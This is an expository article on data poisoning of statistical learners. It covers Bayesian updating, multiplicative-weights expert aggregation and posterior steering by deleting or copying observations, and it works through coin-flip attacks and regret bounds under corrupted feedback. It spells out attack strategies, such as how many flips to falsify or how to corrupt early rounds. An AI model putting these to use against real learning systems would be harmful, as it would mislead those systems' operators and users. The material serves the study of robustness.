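# Can competing predictors resist manipulated data? Bayesian learners, expert weighting and forecasting markets under attack

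## How belief updating selects among predictors, and what an attacker can change

Bayesian inference revises beliefs as evidence comes in. A learner starts with several weighted hypotheses and, after each observation, shifts weight toward those that had given it a high probability. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, mentions spam filtering and document classification among the uses of Bayesian inference. Procedures that weight experts by their track record work in much the same way, as do forecasting markets, where accurate traders grow richer.

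All of these procedures reward accuracy on the data the learner receives. An attacker who controls some of that data, or one of the competing forecasts, can therefore try to make a falsehood look accurate. In computer science, poisoning means changing the data a learner learns from in order to change its conclusions. Bayesian statisticians came to the problem late. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (2026) calls the idea that data arise from a benign process a "foundational but fragile assumption" of the traditional theory.

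### Hypotheses as forecasters

A hypothesis enters the calculation only through the probabilities it gives to observations. For this purpose a physical theory, a statistical model, a human expert and a trader are all predictors: each assigns probabilities to the next observation. The weight on a predictor before the data come in is its prior, and the weight afterwards is its posterior. Bayes' theorem connects them:

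$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,\ell_i}{\bar\ell}$$

Here $w_i$ is the prior weight on hypothesis $i$ and $w_i'$ is its posterior weight. The likelihood $\ell_i$ is the probability that hypothesis $i$ assigned to the observed data. The denominator $\bar\ell$ is the prior-weighted average of the likelihoods, and dividing by it makes the new weights sum to one. Because $\bar\ell$ is the same for every hypothesis, it cancels from the ratio of any two weights. The posterior odds between two hypotheses therefore equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the data are under the first hypothesis than under the second.

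Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so the updates can be kept as a running score. The log loss of a forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a forecaster who gave rain a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.223 if it rains and 1.609 if it stays dry, while one who gave it 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 either way. The logarithm of the odds between two predictors (their log-odds) equals its starting value plus the difference between their total losses. Bayesian updating thus ranks predictors by their total log loss, adjusted for the prior.

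How fast one predictor falls behind another depends on how far each is from the source of the data. If observations come from a distribution $P$ and a predictor forecasts with $Q$, its average extra loss per observation is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

This is zero when $Q$ equals $P$ and positive otherwise. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) calls the environment correctly specified if one of the learner's hypotheses matches the true distribution exactly, and misspecified if none does.

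### Updating as natural selection

Evolutionary biologists use an equation of the same form. In the discrete replicator equation, a population contains several types, type $i$ makes up a share $x_i$ of it, and the fitness $f_i$ of a type is the average number of descendants that each of its members leaves. With $\bar f$ for the mean fitness of the whole population, the share in the next generation is

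$$x_i' = \frac{x_i\, f_i}{\bar f}$$

This becomes Bayes' theorem when the prior replaces the population share, the likelihood replaces fitness, and the average likelihood replaces mean fitness. Harper published the correspondence in 2009, as did the statistician Cosma Shalizi, independently, in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009). Shalizi first reached his convergence results through it. Although Bayesian updating has this form, Iacovacci (2026) points out in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* that many systems grow in proportion to something and then renormalise, and that this alone does not make them instances of Bayesian inference.

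Bayesian updating is in fact an unusually simple case of the replicator equation, and two of its simplicities matter to an attacker.

The likelihood of a hypothesis depends only on its own forecast and the observation, so adding more hypotheses does not change the odds between any two existing ones. Decoy hypotheses can take weight from the others, but they cannot make a false hypothesis gain on a true one. Fitness in biology, by contrast, can depend on the rest of the population. An aggressive animal may do well among timid ones and badly among its own kind. Selection by money may also depend on the other competitors. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, prove that selection by expected payoff cannot take the form of Bayesian updating in games where one strategy dominates another, which is a reason to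 treat prediction markets separately.

Updating is also simple in that it creates no new variants. A hypothesis with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero, so if the truth is missing at the start, no amount of evidence can add it. Akyıldız (2017) showed in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* that when mutation is added to selection, the equation describes prediction in a hidden Markov model, where the thing being inferred changes over time. Such a learner, which Akyıldız prefers to call a tracker, typically forgets the distant past exponentially fast. In a plain Bayesian learner, a falsified observation contributes to the total loss permanently. In a tracker that contribution would fade, but the latest observations, genuine or falsified, would have more influence.

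### Where the weight ends up

If one of the hypotheses is true and the data are honest, posterior weight normally concentrates on that hypothesis. The case where every hypothesis is false is more useful for understanding manipulated data. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior then becomes confined to a limited set of hypotheses, which he called the asymptotic carrier. For independent observations, this set consists of the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true source. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended this result to much richer families of hypotheses.

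Shalizi removed the requirement that observations be independent. A hypothesis's divergence rate is its long-run extra log loss per observation, relative to the process that produces the data. Under his conditions, weight concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence rate, whether or not they are true. The weight on any other hypothesis shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the gap between its divergence rate and the smallest available.

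The conditions matter because putting some prior weight near the best hypothesis is not always enough. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) give examples of this in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*. Shalizi illustrates the danger with a family of hypotheses, each of which predicts that some finite record will repeat forever. Whatever the data so far, one member fits them perfectly but then fails to predict later data, by which time another member fits. The prior has to exclude such hypotheses or give them very little weight. How little depends on the process that generates the data, so nobody can verify the conditions by inspecting the prior alone.

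Shalizi also requires that the average log loss of each hypothesis, relative to the true process, converge to a fixed value. He remarks that it is hard to see how Bayesian updating could succeed if past likelihood were no guide to future results. With a reasonably smooth prior, he adds, a lasting departure from the predicted rates would take bad luck "amounting almost to a conspiracy". An attacker can interfere deliberately, in two ways. Erratic tampering can keep the averages from converging, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. Steady tampering leaves the theorem in force, but it then applies to the altered data. Weight gathers on whichever hypothesis comes closest to the process that the learner observes, and that hypothesis is false about the original process.

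When a model is misspecified, an attacker can sometimes shift the posterior by changing very little data. Berk found that the asymptotic carrier may contain several hypotheses and that the posterior need not converge within it. Suppose a learner observing a fair coin considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.8 or that it is 0.2, and starts with equal odds. Both are equally far from the truth, and after 1,000 flips with 500 heads the odds are still equal. Changing a single tail to a head would make them 16 to 1 in favor of 0.8.

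### A fair coin and a false rival

A learner's beliefs are harder to shift when its hypotheses include the true one. Suppose a learner observing the same fair coin gives equal prior probability to the true hypothesis, that heads has probability 0.5, and a rival hypothesis, that heads has probability 0.8. Of 1,000 flips, 500 land heads.

Each head multiplies the odds on the rival by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, which adds 0.470 to its log-odds. Each tail multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which subtracts 0.916. The honest record therefore leaves the rival's log-odds at 500 × 0.470 − 500 × 0.916, or about −223.1, so the odds are roughly 10⁹⁷ to 1 against it. The divergence formula gives the same answer, since the rival's extra loss averages 0.223 per flip over 1,000 flips.

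An attacker who favours the rival has to make up those 223.1 points. Turning a tail into a head cancels a loss of 0.916 and adds a gain of 0.470, so each change closes the gap by 1.386. Deleting a tail closes it by 0.916, and adding a head closes it by 0.470. Dividing 223.1 by each of these figures and rounding up gives the number of flips the attacker must alter, delete or add.

| Attack | Flips affected | Record the learner sees | Share of heads | Log-odds of the rival |
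|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 500 heads, 500 tails | 50.0% | −223.1 |
| Turn tails into heads | 161 | 661 heads, 339 tails | 66.1% | +0.05 |
| Delete tails | 244 | 500 heads, 256 tails | 66.1% | +0.43 |
| Add heads | 475 | 975 heads, 500 tails | 66.1% | +0.11 |

Every attack in the table stops at 66.1% heads, because the two hypotheses are equally far from the data at that share and the rival is closer above it. The learner switches abruptly, from giving the fair coin a probability of 79% with 160 altered flips to giving the rival more than 99% with 165. A sceptical prior adds little protection. If the learner had started by giving the rival one chance in a million, the attacker would have needed 171 alterations, ten more than before.

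Time is a better defence if the tampering stops. If the attacker turns all 500 tails into heads and then loses access to the data, the rival leads by 470 points. Each honest flip reduces that lead by 0.223 points on average, so the fair coin regains the lead after about 2,100 further flips. To keep the rival in front indefinitely, the attacker must keep altering about 16% of all the flips the learner sees.

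An attacker must also alter more flips to plant a larger falsehood. A rival that gives heads a probability of 0.6 needs only 51 altered flips, because it was not far behind before the attack.

Adding a competing hypothesis can make a particular false hypothesis harder to promote but the true one easier to displace. If the learner also considers a third hypothesis, that heads has probability 0.65, with the same prior as the others, 0.8 still overtakes 0.5 after 161 altered flips, but 0.65 is then far ahead of both. The attacker now needs 230 alterations to put 0.8 in the lead, but only 77 to displace the true hypothesis, 0.5, because 0.65 overtakes it at 577 heads.

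### What separates one attack from another

The coin example doesn't specify who is tampering. In the simplest case, it is an outsider who can alter the data but has no forecast in the contest. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, study such an attacker, who steers a posterior toward a chosen target. An attacker may also belong to the population, as an expert, rater or trader whose own reports compete for weight, or as one person running many false identities, known as sybils. A hypothesis may itself be the problem, even if nobody alters the data, when it forecasts accurately for long enough to gain weight and then misleads.

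Attackers differ as much in what they can change. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, distinguishes data poisoning, in which an adversary inserts or modifies training samples, from model poisoning, in which the adversary controls the model and its parameters. Model poisoning occurs mostly in supply chains and in federated learning, where many participants send updates to a central server, so the attacker is typically a supplier or a participant. The adversary of Carreau and colleagues can only delete or copy true observations. Two of the attacks on the coin are of this kind. Every result left in the record comes from a real flip, and a copied head looks like any other head, so checking values one by one would find no invented result.

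The attack budget is the maximum amount of change an attacker can make, and researchers measure it in different ways. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) considers both an attacker who makes bounded changes to the data and one who replaces up to a fixed number of points with anything. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) counts injected points, and treats the size of the attack as a trade-off between the resources it requires, its success and the risk of detection, since a victim who notices may discard the whole training set. The unit matters when comparing guarantees, because an attacker can produce the same false conclusion about the coin by altering 16% of the record, deleting 24% of it, or adding enough heads that the additions make up 32% of the final record. The unit also matters when comparing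 breakdown points, where a breakdown point is the share of bad data at which an attacker can make a method give any answer.

Analyses that set an attacker's budget usually also assume something about what the attacker knows. Many assume full knowledge of the data and the learner, which NIST calls a white-box attack and justifies as a worst-case test. NIST also notes that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that modern cryptography often relies on, and that most defences are empirical. A proved guarantee is therefore worth having even when its assumptions are narrow, but those assumptions need as much attention as the bound.

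A guarantee about regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best single predictor, can hold while the learner comes to believe something false, because it concerns the record that the attacker has already altered. On the record with 661 heads, the rival's average log loss is 0.693, the same as the fair coin's to three decimals. A learner who adopts the rival has therefore predicted that record as well as anyone could with the two hypotheses available. On honest flips, however, the rival's loss rises to 0.916.

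A learner can predict accurately and still hold false beliefs, even without an attacker. Shalizi gives the example of a process that emits 0s and 1s, where every unbroken run of 1s has even length. All the learner's hypotheses predict the next symbol from a finite number of earlier ones and give every continuation some positive probability, so all of them are wrong. The learner's forecasts nevertheless converge to the best possible ones, as weight moves to hypotheses that use more and more earlier symbols. Yet the learner always considers the sequence 010 possible, although the process never produces it because it contains a run of a single 1.

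## Weighting predictors when the sequence or the scores are falsified

An attacker with no limit on how much data it can falsify could make up every observation the learner receives, choosing each one after seeing the learner's forecast. Even though the data may then contain no truth at all, a learner that combines several predictors can forecast them almost as well as the best of those predictors. This can be proved without assuming anything about where the data come from.

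### A guarantee for every sequence

A Bayesian learner combines predictors by averaging their probabilities for the next observation, weighted by their current posteriors. Sterkenburg (2026) proves in *Solomonoff induction* that this mixture cannot fall far behind any of its members.

Let $\mu_i(x)$ be the probability that predictor $i$ gives to a whole sequence $x$, which is the product of its forecasts for the successive observations. If $w_i$ is the prior weight on predictor $i$, the mixture's own forecasts multiply to

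$$\xi(x) = \sum_j w_j\,\mu_j(x) \;\ge\; w_i\,\mu_i(x)$$

No term of the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one term. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

$$-\log \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log \mu_i(x) + \log\frac{1}{w_i}$$

The left-hand side is the mixture's total log loss, and the first term on the right is the total log loss of predictor $i$. Therefore, the mixture's regret relative to predictor $i$ is at most $\log(1/w_i)$ on any sequence of any length.

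With 1,024 equally weighted predictors, this limit is $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits. One bit is the loss from giving a probability of one half to what happened, and it equals 0.693 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The limit is the same after a hundred observations as after a billion. *Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm* (2022) calls it well known that regret with equal weights is at most the logarithm of the number of predictors.

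A simple case reaches the full allowance. Suppose each of the 1,024 predictors is certain of a different sequence of ten coin flips, so that together they cover every possibility. The mixture gives each sequence a probability of 1/1,024, so it loses exactly 10 bits whichever sequence the attacker writes, while the predictor that was certain of that sequence loses nothing. After the ten flips, the learner has identified that predictor and has no further regret relative to it.

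Under log loss, doubling the number of equally weighted predictors therefore raises the limit by only one bit, and a new predictor that forecasts the record well can reduce the learner's loss by far more than that.

### Weights for bounded losses

Log loss suits probabilities, but a learner may care about some other cost, such as the share of recommendations that users ignore. The multiplicative weights algorithm covers any loss between 0 and 1. The literature on it calls the predictors experts. In round $t$ the learner puts a share $p_{t,i}$ of its trust in expert $i$, and its loss is the average of the experts' losses weighted by those shares. Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, write the shares as

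$$p_{t,i} = \frac{e^{-\eta L_{t-1,i}}}{\sum_j e^{-\eta L_{t-1,j}}}$$

where $L_{t-1,i}$ is the total loss of expert $i$ before round $t$. The step size $\eta$ sets how strongly the learner reacts to differences between experts. With log loss and a step size of 1, the term $e^{-L}$ is the probability that the expert gave to the record so far, and the formula becomes Bayesian updating from equal priors.

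With $N$ experts, $T$ rounds and step size $\eta$, the regret is at most $\log N/\eta + \eta T$, where the logarithm is natural. The first term is large when the step is too small and the learner is slow to leave bad experts, and the second is large when the step is too big and the learner overreacts to noise. Setting $\eta = \sqrt{\log N / T}$ makes the two terms equal and bounds the regret by $2\sqrt{T\log N}$.

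The learner must know $T$ in advance to set this step size, but can avoid this by shrinking the step size as the rounds go by. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, quotes a bound of about $\sqrt{2T\log N}$ for a shrinking step size. With 100 experts, the bound is about 304 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.03 per round, and about 3,035 over a million rounds, or 0.003 per round.

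When an adversary chooses all the losses, no algorithm can guarantee regret of a lower order than $\sqrt{T \log N}$. Regret has to grow even when the losses are random. If two experts' losses are coin flips, their totals drift apart by order $\sqrt T$, and nobody can know beforehand which expert will finish ahead.

### Low regret on a false record

Both guarantees concern regret on the record, which compares the learner with the best predictor on the data that the attacker let through. Regret in the world makes the same comparison on what actually happened. An attacker can keep regret on the record close to zero while regret in the world grows without limit.

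In the coin example, a learner that starts with equal odds on the fair coin and the 0.8 rival has a regret of only about 0.02 nats on the record with 161 altered flips.

Now suppose the learner bets on the real coin but gets its results from the attacker, who still changes one flip in five from tails to heads. The learner soon puts nearly all its weight on the rival, and from then on it loses an extra 0.223 nats per real flip on average. After 10,000 flips, its regret in the world is about 2,200 nats, while its regret on the record can never exceed 0.693 nats because each hypothesis started with a prior of one half.

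Hutter shows in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* that a mixture's forecasts converge to those of the true source if the mixture includes that source. But the coin and the attacker together produce the altered flips, and neither hypothesis matches their 70% share of heads.

The two kinds of regret coincide if the learner eventually receives honest feedback. In *Robust Online Learning*, Ashkezari (2026) studies a game in which an adversary shows the learner a distorted input, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary then reveals the clean input with its true label. The distortion can cause a mistake, but the learner updates only on the clean data. If some hypothesis in the learner's class would have predicted every label correctly under any permitted distortion, an optimal learner's mistakes stay below a limit that depends only on the class and those distortions.

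### A sequence built to defeat the learner

The mixture bound compares the learner only with predictors the learner already considers. One remedy would be to include every predictor that a computer program could implement. There are infinitely many programs, but they can be put in a numbered list, so each can have a positive prior weight while the weights sum to one. The resulting mixture would have bounded regret relative to every computable predictor, on every sequence. But Sterkenburg explains that nobody can run this mixture because it is not itself computable.

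The reason goes back to a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. Given any program that forecasts a sequence of 0s and 1s, one can run it, find a symbol to which it gives a probability of at most one half, make that the next symbol, and repeat the process on the longer sequence. The program loses at least one bit on every observation. Yet the sequence is computable, because the procedure that constructs it is also a program, and a predictor that follows the same procedure forecasts it perfectly. The first program's regret relative to that predictor therefore grows by at least one bit per observation.

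The construction is easy to apply to the coin learner. Its probability for heads always lies between 0.5 and 0.8, so tails is always the less likely symbol and the defeating sequence is an unbroken run of tails. After 1,000 tails, the learner has lost 1,001 bits and the fair-coin hypothesis has lost 1,000, so the learner is within one bit of its best hypothesis, as the mixture bound requires. A predictor certain of tails would have lost none, but it was not among the learner's hypotheses.

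In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg defines the complexity of a sequence or a predictor as the length of the shortest program that produces it. The sequence used in this attack is at most slightly more complex than the predictor it defeats, because its program consists of the predictor's code and a few instructions for reversing the output. An attacker with a copy of the learner's code therefore needs little else. Legg also proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be at least roughly that complex itself, so for any simple learner there are simple sequences that defeat it.

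Randomising the predictions does not help. Legg explains that the attacker can simulate the learner, estimate the probability of each prediction and choose the symbol the learner is least likely to predict, so the learner does no better than guessing. He notes that the statistician Philip Dawid had already pointed out a related failure, which is that every statistical forecasting system is miscalibrated on some sequences, meaning that events do not happen at the rates its probabilities imply.

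Sterkenburg describes how Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin tried to escape the problem with a weaker notion of computability, and shows that a generalised version of Putnam's argument defeats this attempt too. In all these arguments, however, the attacker controls every observation. A learner can have much stronger guarantees when the attacker controls only part of the feedback.

### Honest scores altered within a budget

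Amir and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends content or advertisements. Malicious users distort the feedback, but the operator cares about how well the system serves the genuine ones. The experts are honest, unlike experts who misreport to gain weight, and the attacker falsifies only their scores. Each round has three steps:

1. Every expert receives a true loss between 0 and 1. The losses in each round are an independent draw from one fixed distribution, which the learner does not know.
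2. The attacker sees these losses and replaces them with corrupted losses, also between 0 and 1.
3. The learner, who has to choose its shares without seeing either set, suffers the true losses but observes only the corrupted ones.

The attacker may use everything that has happened so far, including the learner's past choices. Its only restriction is the total amount of corruption. If $\ell_{t,i}$ is the true loss of expert $i$ in round $t$ and $\tilde\ell_{t,i}$ the corrupted one, that total is

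$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_i \left|\tilde\ell_{t,i} - \ell_{t,i}\right|$$

Only the largest change in each round counts toward the budget. Altering one expert's score by 0.5 uses as much of it as altering all 100 scores by 0.5, so adding experts does not increase the budget an attack needs.

Let $\mu_i$ be the true average loss of expert $i$, $\mu_*$ that of the best expert, and $\Delta$ the gap between the true average losses of the best and second-best experts. Amir and colleagues calculate regret from these true losses, as the expected value $R$ of the sum of $p_{t,i}(\mu_i - \mu_*)$ over all rounds and experts. Corruption can therefore raise regret only by misleading the learner about which experts to trust.

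Suppose first that the learner knows the gap and uses a fixed step size $\eta$. The proof has four steps. It begins with the standard bound for multiplicative weights, applied to the corrupted losses:

$$\sum_{t,i} p_{t,i}(\tilde\ell_{t,i} - \tilde\ell_{t,*}) \;\le\; \frac{\log N}{\eta} + \eta \sum_{t,i} p_{t,i}(\tilde\ell_{t,i} - \tilde\ell_{t,*})^2$$

Losses are given here as differences from the best expert's loss. This changes neither the shares nor the regret, because the same number is subtracted from every expert's loss in a round.

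The second step bounds the squared differences. The difference is zero for the best expert. For any other expert, the square is at most 1 and $(\mu_i - \mu_*)/\Delta$ is at least 1, so the square is at most that ratio. The expected value of the last sum is therefore at most $R/\Delta$, even though the losses in it are corrupted.

The third step passes from corrupted to true losses. The corruption can shift the learner's total loss by at most $C$ and the best expert's by at most $C$, so the regret changes by at most $2C$. Combining the three steps gives

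$$R \;\le\; \frac{\log N}{\eta} + 2C + \frac{\eta}{\Delta}R$$

Regret now appears on both sides. With $\eta = \Delta/2$ the last term is $R/2$, and moving it to the left gives the result:

$$R \;\le\; \frac{4\log N}{\Delta} + 4C$$

With 100 experts, a gap of 0.1 and a corruption budget of 50, the bound is 184 + 200, or about 384, whatever the number of rounds. Over a million rounds, that averages less than 0.0004 per round. The guarantee for wholly adversarial losses also applies to the true losses if $2C$ is added, but over a million rounds it comes to about 3,135. Knowing that the true losses come from a fixed distribution therefore gives a much smaller bound in a long contest, though the adversarial guarantee is better in contests shorter than about 9,000 rounds.

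The gap $\Delta$ divides the first term of the bound but not the second. An attacker who corrupts scores by a total of $C$ can give a worse expert a lead proportional to $C$. Honest rounds reduce that lead by $\Delta$ on average, so the learner needs a number of rounds proportional to $C/\Delta$ to recover. It loses about $\Delta$ in each of these rounds, so the gap cancels and the total loss is proportional to $C$. Similarly, if the attacker in the coin example lost access to the data after gaining a lead of 470 nats, the learner would lose about 470 nats before the fair coin regained the lead.

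### When the learner knows neither the gap nor the budget

A learner rarely knows how much better the best expert is than the others ($\Delta$) or how much an attacker can change ($C$). Amir and colleagues prove that the learner needs neither number if its step size shrinks as $\sqrt{\log N/t}$, and that the regret is still of order $\log N/\Delta + C$. Changing the step size adds a term to the analysis, and they show that this term, too, is at most a fraction of the regret plus a constant.

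The constants in that proof are large. Its last line gives $R \le 109\log N/\Delta + 2C + \tfrac{15}{16}R$, which rearranges to $R \le 1{,}744\log N/\Delta + 32C$. With the same 100 experts, gap and budget, this bound is about 81,900 instead of 384. The theorem establishes how regret grows with each quantity, but its numerical bound is weaker than the adversarial guarantee for roughly the first 700 million rounds.

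No learner can improve on the order of growth. Even with honest scores, regret of order $\log N/\Delta$ is unavoidable in the worst case, which Amir and colleagues credit to Mourtada and Gaïffas. For the other term, they describe a simple attack on two experts, one whose true loss is always 0 and one whose true loss is always 1. The attacker reports a loss of 0 for both during the first $C$ rounds. The learner cannot tell which expert is better, so it loses at least $C/2$ on average before the first honest score arrives.

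The guarantee is useful only if the total corruption eventually becomes small compared with the number of rounds. An attacker who can alter the reported losses by $\Delta$ in every round can make the best expert look no better than the runner-up indefinitely. With a gap of $\Delta = 0.1$, a budget of 50 lasts for 500 rounds. If the budget grows with $T$, as it does for the attacker who falsifies one coin flip in five, the bound grows too.

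### Why early corruption can last

Follow the regularised leader and online mirror descent, two standard methods in online learning, both produce multiplicative weights when the step size is fixed. If the step size shrinks, they produce different algorithms, and an attacker can exploit the difference.

Follow-the-regularised-leader, the version behind the guarantee above, multiplies an expert's total past loss by the current step size, so every past round counts equally. Online mirror descent multiplies each round's loss by that round's step size and adds up the results. The steps are larger in early rounds, so those rounds permanently count for more than later ones. A tracker has the opposite weakness, because it forgets the distant past and so gives recent rounds more weight.

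Amir and colleagues construct an attack on the early rounds. For example, if two experts have average losses of 0.45 and 0.55, an attacker with a budget of 50 can report a loss of 1 for the better expert and 0 for the worse in each of the first 50 rounds. Under follow the regularised leader, the better expert is then 50 points behind and makes up 0.1 points per round on average, so it needs another 500 rounds to catch up. Under mirror descent with a step proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, a loss in round 1 counts 50 times as much as one in round 2,500, so the better expert does not catch up until about round 5,000. The learner loses about 0.1 more per round while it follows the wrong expert, so the attack adds roughly 500 to its loss under mirror descent, compared with 55 under follow the regularised leader.

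They prove that, in general, the mirror-descent version has regret of at least order $C/\Delta$ under this attack, or exponentially large in $\sqrt C$, unless the learner knows useful bounds on both the corruption and the gap in advance. On honest data, its guarantee is almost as good as the other version's. In their simulations with two experts, it did better than the other version on honest data but substantially worse once the attacker corrupted the opening rounds.

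### Counting the loss on altered scores

Ito's bound for the same kind of attack looks stronger. For multiplicative weights with a shrinking step, he proves a regret of order

$$\frac{\log N}{\Delta} + \sqrt{\frac{C\log N}{\Delta}}$$

and a matching lower bound, provided the contest is long enough. A hundredfold increase in the corruption budget multiplies the second term by only ten. With 100 experts and a gap of 0.1, that term is about 48 for a budget of 50 and about 480 for a budget of 5,000, before the constant that multiplies it.

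Ito measures regret on the corrupted losses, and he notes explicitly that Amir and colleagues measure it on the uncorrupted losses. He shows that the two measures differ by at most $2C$. His result therefore implies a bound of order $\log N/\Delta + C$ on the uncorrupted losses, the same order that Amir and colleagues had proved. Their result does not imply his square-root bound on the corrupted losses.

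The measures differ when an attacker erases the first $C$ rounds. Both experts have a reported loss of 0 in those rounds, so the learner has no regret on reported losses however it weights them, but its true loss is at least $C/2$. Maximizing regret on reported losses takes a subtler attack. In Ito's lower bound, the attacker shrinks the apparent gap between the experts for about $C/\Delta$ rounds without closing it. The learner then takes longer to identify the best expert, and the delay adds to its reported losses.

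The appropriate measure depends on what the attacker changed. Ito argues that if the experts' predictions are themselves corrupted and the learner acts on them, the learner really suffers the corrupted losses. If the attacker changed only what the learner observes, as with false clicks on a recommendation system, the true losses are the right ones to count.

Ito's analysis also gives much better constants for learners that know neither the gap nor the budget. The table applies each bound to 100 experts, a gap of 0.1 and a budget of 50.

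| Step size | Analysis | Must know the gap? | Losses counted | Regret at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at half the gap | Amir and colleagues | Yes | True | 384 |
| Shrinks with time | Amir and colleagues | No | True | about 81,900 |
| Shrinks with time | Ito | No | Corrupted | roughly 5,000 |
| Adapts to the spread of the experts' losses | Ito | No | Corrupted | roughly 1,000 |

Adding $2C$, here 100, to the last two figures gives limits on regret in the world. A learner with the adaptive step therefore has regret of at most roughly 1,100 without being given either number. This is about three times the limit for a learner that is given the gap.

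### Rare and very large losses

All these results assume losses between 0 and 1, which limits the damage any single falsified score can do. Losses in financial markets have no such limit. In *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate*, Moulin, Esposito and van der Hoeven (2025) assume only that the average squared loss is bounded. They found that a term in earlier guarantees, often the largest single loss, could exceed the rest of the bound even though researchers had treated it as minor, and they designed algorithms that avoid it.

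Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, allow still wilder losses and include a corruption budget. They require only that the average of $|\ell|^{1+\epsilon}$ be at most some number $\theta$, where $\epsilon$ lies between 0 and 1 and a smaller value permits more extreme losses. Their bound is of order

$$\left(\frac{\theta}{\Delta}\right)^{1/\epsilon}\log N \;+\; \left(\frac{\theta C}{\Delta}\right)^{1/(1+\epsilon)}(\log N)^{\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)}$$

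With $\epsilon = 1$ and $\theta = 1$, this reduces to Ito's earlier bound. With $\epsilon = 1/2$, the corruption term grows as $C^{2/3}$, so making the corruption budget $C$ 100 times larger multiplies the term by about 22, compared with 10 when $\epsilon = 1$. Regret is again measured on the losses the learner observes, so the bound does not cover regret on the uncorrupted losses.

The first term is large because an expert with rare but large losses can look perfect for a long time. In the example behind their lower bound, the best expert never loses anything. If $\epsilon = 1/2$, $\theta = 1$ and the gap is 0.1, each of the others loses 100 about once in 1,000 rounds and nothing otherwise. One such loss rules an expert out, but until it happens the learner cannot tell that expert from the best one. An attacker could protect a bad expert by hiding only a few rounds, although each would use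 100 of the budget.

Discarding extreme scores is the usual defence, but Shibukawa and Ito show that a discarded score can still distort later updates. With $\epsilon$ below 1, the algorithms of Moulin and colleagues ignored a sudden, very large loss in the update itself, but the loss still inflated the scale that sets the size of later updates, so the learner reacted too weakly to everything that followed. Shibukawa and Ito constructed the example to prove a lower bound, but an attacker able to produce a single enormous score might slow such a learner in the same way.

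Their own algorithms reduce the effect of an extreme loss on the scale. One attains the bound above when the learner knows $\epsilon$ and $\theta$, and a matching lower bound shows that the order of this bound is the best possible. Another needs neither number, but its bound has $\log(NT)$ in place of $\log N$ and so grows slowly with the length of the contest. It is still an open problem whether a learner can avoid that growth without knowing how extreme the losses may be.

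## Steering a posterior by deleting or copying a few observations

Statisticians often fit a Bayesian model once, to a finished dataset, and act on the resulting posterior. An attacker who can alter the dataset before the model is fitted can see all the data when planning each change. Carreau and colleagues study an attacker who can only delete or copy true observations. This attacker can reverse the conclusion of a large study with a few such changes.

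### A weight for every observation

An attack consists of a whole-number weight $w_i$ for each observation. A weight of 0 deletes the observation, 1 leaves it alone and 2 duplicates it. Each possible value of the model's parameters $\theta$ is a hypothesis, with prior $\pi(\theta)$, and it gives observation $x_i$ the likelihood $p(x_i \mid \theta)$. After the attack, the learner's posterior is

$$\pi_w(\theta) = \frac{1}{Z(w)}\;\pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid \theta)^{w_i}$$

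where $Z(w)$ makes the total probability equal to one. The attacker chooses a target posterior $\pi_A$ and looks for the weights that minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D(\pi_A \,\|\, \pi_w)$. Deletions and extra copies together may not exceed a budget $B$, and no observation may appear more than $L$ times.

Writing out the divergence gives

$$D(\pi_A \,\|\, \pi_w) = \text{constant} \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{A}[\log p(x_i \mid \theta)] \;+\; \log Z(w)$$

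where $\mathbb{E}_A$ is an average over the target posterior. The sum is linear in the weights, so any curvature comes from $\log Z(w)$. The second derivatives of $\log Z(w)$ form the covariance matrix of the observations' log-likelihoods under the induced posterior. A variance is never negative, so the function never curves downward, and the divergence is convex. If the attacker could use fractional weights, any attack that no small adjustment improves would therefore be the best available.

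The slope of the divergence with respect to a single weight is a difference between two averages:

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial w_i} = \mathbb{E}_{w}[\log p(x_i \mid \theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{A}[\log p(x_i \mid \theta)]$$

The first average is over the induced posterior and the second is over the target. An attacker can estimate both using only parameter values sampled from the two distributions, without calculating $Z(w)$, which is intractable in most models, or having a formula for the target. The reverse divergence, $D(\pi_w \,\|\, \pi_A)$, would require such a formula.

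In the coin example from the first section, if nearly all the posterior weight is on the fair coin and the target puts all its weight on the 0.8 rival, the slope is 0.916 for a tail and −0.470 for a head. Deleting a tail therefore lowers the divergence by 0.916 and copying a head lowers it by 0.470, the same amounts by which these edits narrowed the gap between the two hypotheses.

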